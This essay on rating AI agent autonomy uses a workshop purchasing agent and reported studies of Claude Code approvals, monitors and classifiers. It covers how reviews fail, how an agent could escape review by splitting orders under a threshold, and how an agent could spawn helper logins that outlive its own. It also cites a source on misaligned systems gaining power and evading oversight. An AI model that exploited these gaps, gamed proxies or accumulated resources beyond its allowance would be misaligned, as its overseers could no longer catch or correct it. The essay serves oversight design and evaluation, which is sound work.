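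Suppose a workshop manager tells the purchasing agent to get something suitable for Thursday's visitors. The agent can finish the job in five minutes with a single order, but first it has to decide whether the visitors need lunch or hard hats, how much to spend and what impression the company wants to make. If the context contains no answers to those questions, the instruction is level 3.

The number of steps, like the time a task takes, is a poor guide to how abstract the goal is. An agent that pays 400 invoices by the same rule takes at least 400 steps, but its goal is still at level 1.

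Difficulty can also mislead. If a mathematician asks an agent to prove a particular theorem and any valid proof will do, the rating should be low however hard the theorem is, because none of the choices left open matters to the mathematician. Leaving the method open sounds like level 3, but the list of choices is a better guide here than the wording of the level. Skill at elaborate planning is closer to what the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel call goal complexity.

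A long time horizon is weak evidence that a system will handle a vague goal well, because testers who score many models on the same task need a goal exact enough to score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, objects in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that the tests behind METR's time-horizon measure leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

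AI companies also give their own systems long tasks with narrow goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", its name for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

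### Who turns the goal into orders

Turning an instruction to keep the workshops stocked into an order for gloves takes several stages of work, and a principal can delegate some of them and keep the others. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) sets out these stages for supply chains and distinguishes five levels of autonomy, L1 to L5, by the earliest stage at which the agent has the main responsibility.

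| Stage | What the purchasing agent or its principal might do | The agent takes the lead from |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | Decide that "stocked" means enough for two weeks | L4 |
| Breaking the goal down | Set sub-goals: forecast use, find cheaper suppliers, keep a reserve of critical parts | L3 |
| Forming tasks | Decide to get three quotes for drill bits on Monday | L2 |
| Executing tasks | Request the quotes and place the order | L1 |

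The human owns the goal at every level, including L5. At L3, for example, a manager decides what "stocked" means, and the agent does everything from the sub-goals onwards. Likewise, at level 4 of the working scale, the company owns the aim of making the workshops competitive, but this gives it little control because almost any purchase could serve such a broad aim.

The stages help an assessor see where the important choices are made. If the company's staff write the sub-goals each month, the agent's goal abstraction is lower than the original instruction suggests, because the agent never works directly from that instruction. But L1 to L5 don't match the working scale exactly. An agent that turns "restock gloves in all 20 workshops" into 20 sub-goals has broken a goal down, as at L3, but it needed no judgement about what the company wanted, so it would be at level 2 on the working scale.

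Trumpler and colleagues also calculate an autonomy score from records of who delegated each task, whom the agent consulted and who worked on it jointly. They tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each participant orders stock from its supplier. Autonomy was only weakly related to costs. More autonomy helped participants nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer. The score combines several kinds of independence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a vague goal. It is still some evidence against assuming that an agent with more freedom will buy better, particularly for a company near the customer.

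### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic applied a rating scale to its own research and development and reported that its Claude models led 26% of the work. It published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside two other kinds of measurement, which cover the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

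The scale comes from Epoch AI, which listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5. It wanted a list comparable to O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, and at 2, it assists a person who does most of the work. At 3, it collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task "from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

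*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at its 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings.

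Claude led 26% of the work measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, as Reuters also reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, published by KSL.

The rating concerns who does a task, and somebody else may have chosen the task and set its goal, so it doesn't show that Claude makes a quarter of Anthropic's research decisions. For example, one item on Epoch AI's list is watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong. An AI system could lead that from start to finish while deciding very little about what the company wants. The definition of "leads" also combines a broad request with human approval of the results, so it covers both goal abstraction and unsupervised action. Most of the work Claude leads is probably at level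 2 or 3 on the working scale, although Anthropic's figures can't confirm this.

The ratings are also less precise than a figure like 26% suggests. Epoch AI calls its own scores "quite subjective", and Anthropic had one Claude model assess the work of others. The written records would not have included work that people settled in conversation. The jump from February is hard to interpret because a task counts only once its rating rises from 3 to 4. If many tasks were just below 4, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of them up at once.

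An outside check would help, and Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators monitor measures like these. METR has already examined how much AI speeds up research at the company, with unusually good access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

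### How abstract goals go wrong

A delegate can misread a broad goal while staying inside every limit its principal has set. One cause is a missing constraint, usually one that seemed too obvious to write down. Suppose an agent is asked to reduce the cost of keeping a workshop stocked, and a supplier offers a 30% discount on a year's supply of solvent. The agent places an order for $1,900, just under its $2,000 limit. The order does reduce the cost, but the workshop has nowhere legal to store the drums of flammable liquid. Nobody mentioned storage because an experienced human buyer would have thought of it.

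The company can add a storage rule after the solvent arrives, but it can't write every such rule in advance. It will find more of them by working out the cheapest way to satisfy the instruction and then looking for problems with it.

Another cause is a proxy, a number that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Suppose the agent judges cost by the price of each item, so it buys $4 drill bits instead of $9 ones. The cheap bit lasts for 50 holes and the better one for 200. If the company's workshops drill 10,000 holes a month, they need 200 cheap bits for $800 in total or 50 better ones for $450. The agent costs the company an extra $350 a month, although by its own measure it has saved more than half the price of every bit. Staff also have to change bits 150 more times a month, which takes seven and a half hours at three minutes per change.

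Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The robotic claw that only appeared to hold a ball is another example, because the evaluator's approval was the proxy. Measuring the year's bill would fix the problem with the drill bits, but that bill is also a proxy, since it leaves out the morning a mechanic spent waiting for a part.

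The agent can also read its scope too widely or too narrowly. If it decides that low costs require lower consumption, it might refuse to send more paint to a workshop that uses a lot of it. Tallinn and Ngo's rule forbids this, because the company asked the agent to buy supplies rather than ration them. If the agent decides that "supplies" means only things that staff use up, it might ignore a worn compressor hose, and the workshop could lose two days when the hose bursts.

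The narrow reading is harder to catch. Staff who read the order log may notice a strange purchase, but the log contains no entry for a hose that the agent never ordered. To find such errors, the company also has to hear from the workshops.

Exact goals can also fail. A standing order for 500 pairs of gloves every Friday, which is at level 1, would keep sending gloves to a workshop that had closed for repairs. A delegate with a broader goal might stop. A high rating for goal abstraction therefore means that the principal is relying more on the delegate's judgement. Whether that is worse than relying on a fixed instruction depends on how good the judgement is and how often circumstances change.

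### Whether a capable delegate can work out the rest

One could object that these examples assume a stupid agent. A capable language model would probably account for the fact that workshops can't store unlimited solvent and that drill bits wear out. It can use the company's past orders to find that most workshops held about two weeks' stock, and keep to that level. People give one another vague instructions all the time and seldom end up with far too much stock.

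This reply is fairly convincing about the missing constraints. Common knowledge settles many choices that the wording leaves open, and the rating procedure already excludes any choice that context settles. If any competent buyer would check for storage space, and the agent can find out how much there is, storage is no longer an open choice.

This argument has less force where the context doesn't show what the company wants. The finance department may want lower bills while the workshop managers want full shelves, and the company may never have decided between them. Even a very capable agent can't infer the company's intention if it hasn't formed one. The agent has to choose, and its choice may look like an inference because it can give sensible reasons for it. Past orders don't settle the question, because they record what the company did, including habits it wanted the agent to improve.

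Capability also doesn't lower the rating for the choices that remain. An excellent buyer and a poor one given the same instruction have the same amount to decide, though the excellent one will decide better. That difference may well be a reason to accept a level 3 instruction for one agent and refuse it for another. The company could test how well its agent decides by taking 50 past cases with unclear instructions, hiding what the managers chose, and comparing the agent's choices with theirs. A good result would be evidence about ordinary purchases, but weaker evidence about a shortage the company has never faced.

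The agent could also ask for a preference or an approval before it continues, while staying responsible for the task. Trumpler and colleagues call this consultation. If the agent asks which workshop should go short and a manager decides, the agent's goal becomes a little less abstract. Answering takes the manager's time, and if the agent asked about every box size, the manager would soon start answering without reading the questions. A useful agent has to tell which choices matter to its principal, so the company should also test whether it can.

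### Completing a task and governing a society

A level 4 instruction to an AI system far more capable than today's might be to run an economy well. In November 2026, leading AI companies argued in public about whether anyone should ever give a system that kind of authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Starting from cases like self-driving cars, they argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

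Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

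Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei objected to Axios blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task. He opposes letting AI govern society because he thinks efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He favours letting it complete whole tasks in many cases, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. But he would slow or stop some automation, for example if it threatened severe job losses or if AI were developing its own successors without adequate human supervision.

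Axios stood by its report. Amodei cited essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, but he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

His distinction resembles the one between the upper levels of the working scale. A car with a destination has a goal at about level 2. Designing a cancer drug is level 3, because the outcome is stated but the designer must weigh effectiveness against side effects. Governing is level 4, because a government must decide which outcomes to pursue and whose interests should give way.

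However, "from beginning to end" is the wrong place to draw the line, because it describes how much of the work the AI does rather than how abstract its goal is. A system that keeps a patient's oxygen within a range set by a doctor has an exact goal, even though it makes life-critical decisions, perhaps for days without help. A system that allocates the last ventilator in the hospital may make only one decision, but unless the hospital has given it a rule, it has to decide whose claim is stronger, which is a small governing decision even though it looks like a task.

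One of Amodei's examples falls in this middle ground. Mills recounts that in a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, and that these judgements could derive from human values. Distributing money is a task whose output anyone can check, but deciding which human values should govern the distribution is level 4. An instruction to follow "human values" would leave nearly all of that decision to the system.

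Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Human control is difficult to maintain partly because a principal can lose control of a goal without agreeing to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within a couple of decades people will have "no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

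The same thing can happen on a small scale in purchasing. Suppose the workshop agent starts to propose its own targets each quarter, and the managers approve them without changes because they have found its proposals sensible. The written instruction is still to keep the workshops stocked at low cost, which is a level 3 goal. But if the managers can no longer explain the reasons for the targets, the assessor should rate the agent at level 4.

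## Rating how freely the system acts without review

Staff at the workshop company read the purchasing agent's order log once each working day. The protection this gives depends on what they can still do about an order when they see it. The working scale therefore has four levels of unsupervised action, based on when someone who can stop or correct the agent reviews its work.

| Level | When someone reviews | How the company might arrange it | What the agent can do before the review |
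|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before every action | A buyer approves each order before the agent sends it | Prepare orders |
| 2 | Before the agent starts on a plan, or before certain listed actions | A manager approves Monday's buying list, or approves only new suppliers and orders above $1,000 | Carry out the plan, or do anything that isn't on the list |
| 3 | Afterwards, while someone can still undo the action | Staff read the log each morning and can cancel the previous day's orders | Place a day's orders |
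| 4 | Not routinely | The log goes to a mailbox that nobody opens until a workshop complains | Whatever its access allows, until somebody complains |

The agent is at level 3 when staff can still cancel or return an order after reading about it. They can probably do this with gloves, which many suppliers will take back for a week or two. If a supplier cuts steel to size on the afternoon of the order, staff can't cancel or return it the next morning, so buying cut steel is at level 4 even though it appears in the same log as the gloves.

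The rating can also depend on the day an order is placed. If a supplier accepts cancellations for 48 hours, staff have time to cancel an order from Tuesday afternoon but not one from Friday afternoon, because nobody reads the log until Monday. Whoever reads the log also needs the power to cancel orders. If a trainee reads it every morning but can't cancel anything until the purchasing manager returns from holiday, the trainee provides no review until then.

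How much freedom the agent has at level 2 depends on the plan or list. A plan that sets out 40 orders with quantities and prices leaves the agent with almost as little freedom as level 1, while a plan to "buy what the workshops need this week" leaves it nearly as free as having no plan. A list doesn't settle what happens to actions that aren't on it. If a manager approves orders above $1,000 and nobody looks at the smaller ones, the large orders are at level 1 and the small ones are at level 4. Level 2 fits the whole arrangement only if the company has considered the possible effects of the small orders and can accept them. Otherwise the assessor should rate the two groups separately.

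### Five roles for the user in one research task

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement, so each of their five levels is a role for the user. To compare the roles, they imagine that in each role the user asks the same model, with the same tools and computer, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

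| User's role | How the research proceeds | Nearest level on the working scale |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code | 1 |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time | 2 |
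| Consultant | The agent plans and does the research. The user comments on the plan, answers questions and can pause the work, but may have no way to take it over | 2 |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential step | 2 if those steps include the ones that matter, otherwise 3 or 4 |
| Observer | The agent does everything. The user can watch it and switch it off | 3 or 4 |

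The user roles and the review levels match only loosely. Whether the user can take over matters to a product designer, but collaborators and consultants both see a plan before the agent acts on it, so both arrangements are at level 2. Observers are harder to place, because one might check each source as the agent adds it while another is away for the weekend, and both have the same role. Similarly, Sheridan and Verplank's ladder gives a computer the same level whether or not anyone reads its reports. The roles describe how developers expect people to be involved, so an assessor still has to check whether people are involved in that way.

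Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. Suppose the workshop company puts a checking agent between the purchasing agent and its suppliers. The purchasing agent now has an approver, although no person has seen the order. An assessor can reasonably count this as review if the checking agent can block orders and the company has evidence that it blocks the right ones. But the assessor should record that the reviewer is software, because the company has delegated the reviewing as well as the buying.

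### What to measure

Four measures can give an assessor firmer evidence than a description of the arrangement, but each can make a system look better supervised than it is.

One measure is the share of decisions with a mandatory gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person. Suppose the workshop agent places 300 orders in a month, of which 20 are above $1,000 and need approval. The gate covers about 7% of orders, but if those 20 average $1,500, it covers $30,000, half the monthly budget. Both figures are correct, but neither includes decisions that never become orders, such as letting a workshop run out of paint.

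The share also depends on what counts as a decision. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. A rater would conclude that Claude was in charge if they counted every command, but that the user was if they counted only choices of approach.

The number of human interventions per completed task is easy to record, but it can fall either because an agent improves or because people stop checking its work. For example, two agents might both finish a month without an intervention, one because staff read its log and found nothing wrong, and the other because nobody opened its log. Dividing by completed tasks also leaves out jobs that the agent abandoned or that a person had to finish, so it is better to divide by tasks started and report these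 failures separately.

Anthropic reports that its staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This is probably good news, because the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which would be surprising if people had merely stopped paying attention. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

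The running time between human inputs measures how long an agent continues alone, but not how much it does. The purchasing agent could place all 30 of a day's orders in a minute. A human input also isn't necessarily a review, since someone can reset the running time by typing "continue" without reading anything. The assessor should also exclude time when the agent is idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reported for Fortune that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person.

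The time to notice and stop is the closest measure of unsupervised action. It includes the time until someone looks, the time they then take to realise that something is wrong, and the time it then takes to stop the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong parts at 9:30 am on Friday, just after staff have read the log. They see the orders at 9:00 am on Monday, work out by noon that the parts are wrong, and get the agent's login revoked at 2:00 pm. In those 76.5 hours, a limit of 30 orders a day would allow up to 120 orders. How much those orders could cost depends on the agent's resources.

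The average time taken to notice a mistake is the measure to use if the company can have only one, but records of past incidents can make the result look better than it is. A mistaken order that nobody ever questions has no detection time, so it is left out of the average. A company whose reviewers catch only the most obvious mistakes may therefore have an excellent average. To find out whether its reviewers miss other mistakes, the company has to make some on purpose and see if anyone notices.

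### How people supervise Claude in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study is one of the few large sources of data on how people supervise agents. It used a sample of nearly a million tool calls from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine these only one call at a time. The study also used Claude Code sessions, which are overwhelmingly about software. Anthropic could follow these sessions from start to finish, and some of the results come from a sample of 500,000 of them.

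Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works alone by timing its turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and this changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. These long turns matter more than the median to a principal who wants to know how much the agent can do before anyone checks its work.

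Turn length rose smoothly even when Anthropic released new models. If better models had been the only cause, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the product and giving it more ambitious work. But turn length is only a crude measure of how ambitious the work is, because an agent that divides a job among several helpers can do more in the same time.

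Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. The product's default settings also steer new users towards approving each step.

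The reasons users interrupted also make the 9% less reassuring. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Most of these are ordinary reasons to interrupt someone you are working with, so they show that a person was present but not that the person would have noticed a dangerous command.

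Claude also paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic regards these pauses as a form of oversight. They are useful, but a principal shouldn't count them as gates, because the agent decides when to pause, and the purchasing agent won't ask about ordering a year's supply of solvent if it is confident that the order is a good idea.

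The study's most worrying result for a principal is probably that people were less likely to be involved in complex work, which is harder to check. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. This is partly because a person can't approve every step of a task that takes thousands. Experienced users, who tend to leave the agent alone, may also do more of the complex work.

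Claude also made these estimates. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, so its errors mostly overstate that involvement, and the true figures are probably below 87% and 67%. For example, it could mistake a message that a customer had given the agent to analyse for one from someone directing the work. The gap of 20 percentage points is less certain, because Claude may have made this mistake more often on one kind of task than on the other.

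Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed definition of each score and treats the results only as comparisons. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real.

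### Who sees the actions that monitors flag

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its oversight of the many agents it runs itself, which IT之家 reported. One monitoring system checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change the action. In August, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or one in 47,000, for a total of at least 21,000.

Another system looks at what agents have already done. It marks one or two in every thousand activities for further review and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to a person.

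People may still look at the rest, because many of these agents work for an employee who may be watching, or who will use the result and notice if it is wrong. But within the central monitoring system, software does almost all of the reviewing. A person can correct a harmful action that reaches this stage only if the software has flagged it and ranked it near the top.

The block rate doesn't measure how well the system works. Suppose all 21,000 blocked actions were harmful. If the system catches nine in ten harmful actions, about 2,300 others got through in August, and if it catches only half, another 21,000 did. The block rate is one in 47,000 in both cases. To find out which is closer, Anthropic would have to test the system with actions it already knows are harmful.

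### Why reviewers miss things

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why putting a person in charge of watching a machine often fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But even a well-motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over also requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. The operator of a very reliable machine therefore gets the least practice, and has to step in only when something has gone badly wrong.

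Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people do, a person can't check those decisions one by one as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This problem applies especially to AI. Bainbridge noted that making the operator keep a log doesn't solve it, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

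The workshop company could easily end up in this position. The storekeeper who reads the log used to buy the drill bits and knew what they cost. After a year and roughly 250 uneventful logs, they may no longer remember whether $14 is a normal price. The company would still have a person reviewing every order, but that person would be much less likely to catch a bad one.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects this research tradition with *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the main limit on what the agents could produce.

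Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote, without checking any of it. One employee described having "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Employees have responded by monitoring their agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, this kind of "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions.

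When attention is this scarce, a company may want to remove gates so that its agents can do more without waiting. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. The same doubt applies to the workshop company. If the purchasing agent waits three hours for someone to approve an order of gloves that nobody needs until next week, the delay does almost no harm. The company should find out how much harm waiting does before it gives up a review to avoid it.

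### Testing the people who approve

The best evidence that approval can be a formality is Anthropic's decision to stop relying on it by default in Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, for several kinds of subscription, a program called a classifier would decide which commands could run. Users can still switch back to approving commands themselves.

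量子位's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* gives the evidence for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This alone doesn't prove they were careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. They may have read the plans more carefully, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

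To test whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic used a research supplier to recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on programming tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, an obviously dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it had no effect, but the supplier recorded the answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

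The human testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's results didn't change with session length. Fatigue or habit made the testers worse, but they approved most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier had missed. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. The numbers are small, but some commands may be hard for both people and software to recognise, so a company that uses both shouldn't assume that one will catch what the other misses.

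Anthropic had a reason to show that human approval works poorly, because it was introducing an automatic replacement for it. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software company Unless, argues instead that these results are credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make its own product look bad. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files. But even if real users did three times as well as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

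Data from actual use show the same pattern. Anthropic had a model rate the severity of each action in sessions from May and June 2026 that its security systems had flagged. It then looked for seriously harmful actions, comparable to deleting records from a live database, that the user hadn't clearly asked for. These occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved commands and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so some of the difference may be due to who they were and what they were doing.

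Many users had stopped approving commands one by one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let commands run without approval. Nearly half of those users had allowed every command or something equally broad, such as anything run in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Unless concludes that approving actions one at a time creates a queue that people learn to focus on clearing. It favors limits that someone sets in advance and the system enforces. On the working scale, this supports a well-designed level 2 over a level 1 that generates hundreds of requests. Anthropic had made a related argument in February, advising policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. It thought such rules would slow work without necessarily making it safer, and that it matters more whether someone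 is in a position to intervene.

This seems right for programming, where requests arrive constantly and most are trivial. It is less clear for a manager who approves three supply contracts a week, has an hour for each and will have to explain any that go wrong. It isn't safe to assume that such a manager catches 13.6% of bad contracts, or 90%, but the company can measure the rate by planting some errors of its own. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags to check whether screeners are paying attention.

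The workshop company could add 20 false entries to the order log over two months. One might be an order at twice the usual price, and another an order of solvent for a workshop with nowhere to store it. The entries must never reach a supplier. Staff should know that the company runs such tests but not when. The company should place some entries near the end of long logs, where tired readers are most likely to miss them, and record how long staff take to notice each one. It should also count how many genuine orders staff wrongly question.

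If staff find 12 of the 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but with so few entries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The test also covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so staff who always spot a doubled price may still miss an agent that buys slightly too much of everything each week.

A poor detection rate should change the rating. If a person must approve every order but stops only one bad order in seven, the granted autonomy is at level 1 while the effective autonomy is nearer level 4. No fixed detection rate separates the levels, so the assessor should write the rate next to the rating so the principal can see both.

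### Reading everything or reading a fifth

A company whose reviewers miss harmful actions may do better to have them review fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. If staff review all 1,000 and recognise 60% of the harmful ones, they catch 6 and miss 4.

Now suppose the staff review only the 200 actions that look riskiest, a fifth as many as before. These include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. With more time for each action, the staff recognise 90% of the harmful ones they review, so on average they catch 7.2 and miss 0.8. They also miss the 2 outside the 200, which brings the total missed to 2.8, fewer than when they reviewed more actions.

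The general formula is

harmful actions missed = H × (1 − s × d),

where H is the number of harmful actions, s is the share of them that the reviewers look at, and d is the share they recognise when they do. Reviewing everything makes s equal to 1, so the reviewers miss 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. The chosen fifth gives 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.8. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

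| What staff review | Share of harmful actions included (s) | Share of those recognised (d) | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 60% | 4.0 |
| A well-chosen fifth, read more carefully | 80% | 90% | 2.8 |
| A well-chosen fifth, read no more carefully | 80% | 60% | 5.2 |
| A less well-chosen fifth, read more carefully | 60% | 90% | 4.6 |
| A random fifth, read more carefully | 20% | 90% | 8.2 |

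Selective review performs better only if s × d is greater than 0.6. If the selection includes 80% of the harmful actions, staff have to recognise more than 75% of those. If they recognise 90%, the selection has to include more than two-thirds of the harmful actions.

The staff could plausibly catch more errors when they review fewer actions, because they have more time for each one. In ten hours they can spend 36 seconds on each of 1,000 actions or three minutes on each of 200, and three minutes is long enough to look up a price or phone a workshop. But they might spend the extra time on other work, so the company would have to repeat its test with planted errors under the new arrangement rather than assume that detection has risen to 90%.

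Choosing which actions to review is harder, since it requires knowing in advance what harmful actions look like. The workshop company might select orders from new suppliers, orders for unusually large quantities and orders just below the agent's $2,000 limit. If it reviews only orders above $1,000, an agent that splits its purchases into smaller orders will escape review, intentionally or not, and so will a supplier who has noticed that nobody questions invoices for $950. Reviewing orders from the log also can't reveal purchases the agent should have made but didn't, such as the compressor hose.

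The calculation also treats all harmful actions as equally bad. If the two harmful actions outside the selection are a large contract and a leak of customers' details, missing 2.8 could be much worse than missing 4. The company should therefore choose which actions to review by how much harm each could do and whether anyone could undo it, as well as by how likely each is to be wrong.

The company should also keep checking some of the actions that its rule leaves out. In this example, 800 actions go unreviewed and 2 of them are harmful. If staff also read 50 of the 800 at random, they have about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the two. Over 12 batches like this one, the chance of finding at least one harmful action rises to about 79%. A random sample this small won't prevent much harm by itself, but when staff find a harmful order, the company learns what kind its rule misses and can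 start selecting that kind for review.

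## Rating what resources the system controls

Staff at the workshop company will miss some bad orders however the company arranges its reviews. The harm those orders do depends on the resources the purchasing agent controls. The working scale has four levels of resource control.

| Level | What the delegate controls | How the company might arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. It reads and advises | The agent reads stock counts and sends a buyer a shopping list |
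| 2 | A small, fixed allotment that the principal can take back | The agent has a prepaid card with $500 a week for gloves and screws |
| 3 | Large or shared assets, or the power to bind the principal | The agent spends the budget of all 20 workshops and orders in the company's name |
| 4 | Assets with no effective ceiling, including the power to acquire more or pass them on | The agent can open credit accounts with new suppliers and give other agents their own logins |

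An allotment is small if the principal could lose all of it without changing any plans. The same $500 may therefore be small for the company and large for a student.

The purchasing agent is at level 3 because it can place 30 orders a day, each for up to $2,000, from a budget that 20 workshops share, and each order obliges the company to pay. The order limit alone would suggest level 2. If the agent also signed a three-year lease on a machine at $1,500 a month, it would spend $1,500 this month and commit the company to $54,000 in total.

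At level 4 the delegate's resources can grow. Suppose the ordering software allows 30 orders a day for each login, and the agent can create logins for helper agents. With three helpers it can place 120 orders a day, and the helpers may keep working after the company cancels the agent's own login.

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, worry about a much larger version of this problem. They expect misaligned systems might accumulate economic, political or technological power, because power is useful for almost any goal. They also doubt that people could simply switch off a highly capable system that already had a lot of power, and point out that corporations with large-scale goals have found many ways to evade oversight. A purchasing agent with a credit line has far less power, but an assessor can still ask whether it can increase what it controls without anyone's agreement.

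The closest published scale measures efficacy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define as an agent's ability to affect its environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates efficacy by both how much an agent can change and where it acts: in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly on physical objects. The levels run from E.0, for any agent that only observes, to E.5. An agent with limited powers over physical objects is at E.3, as is one with intermediate powers that it can use only through people.

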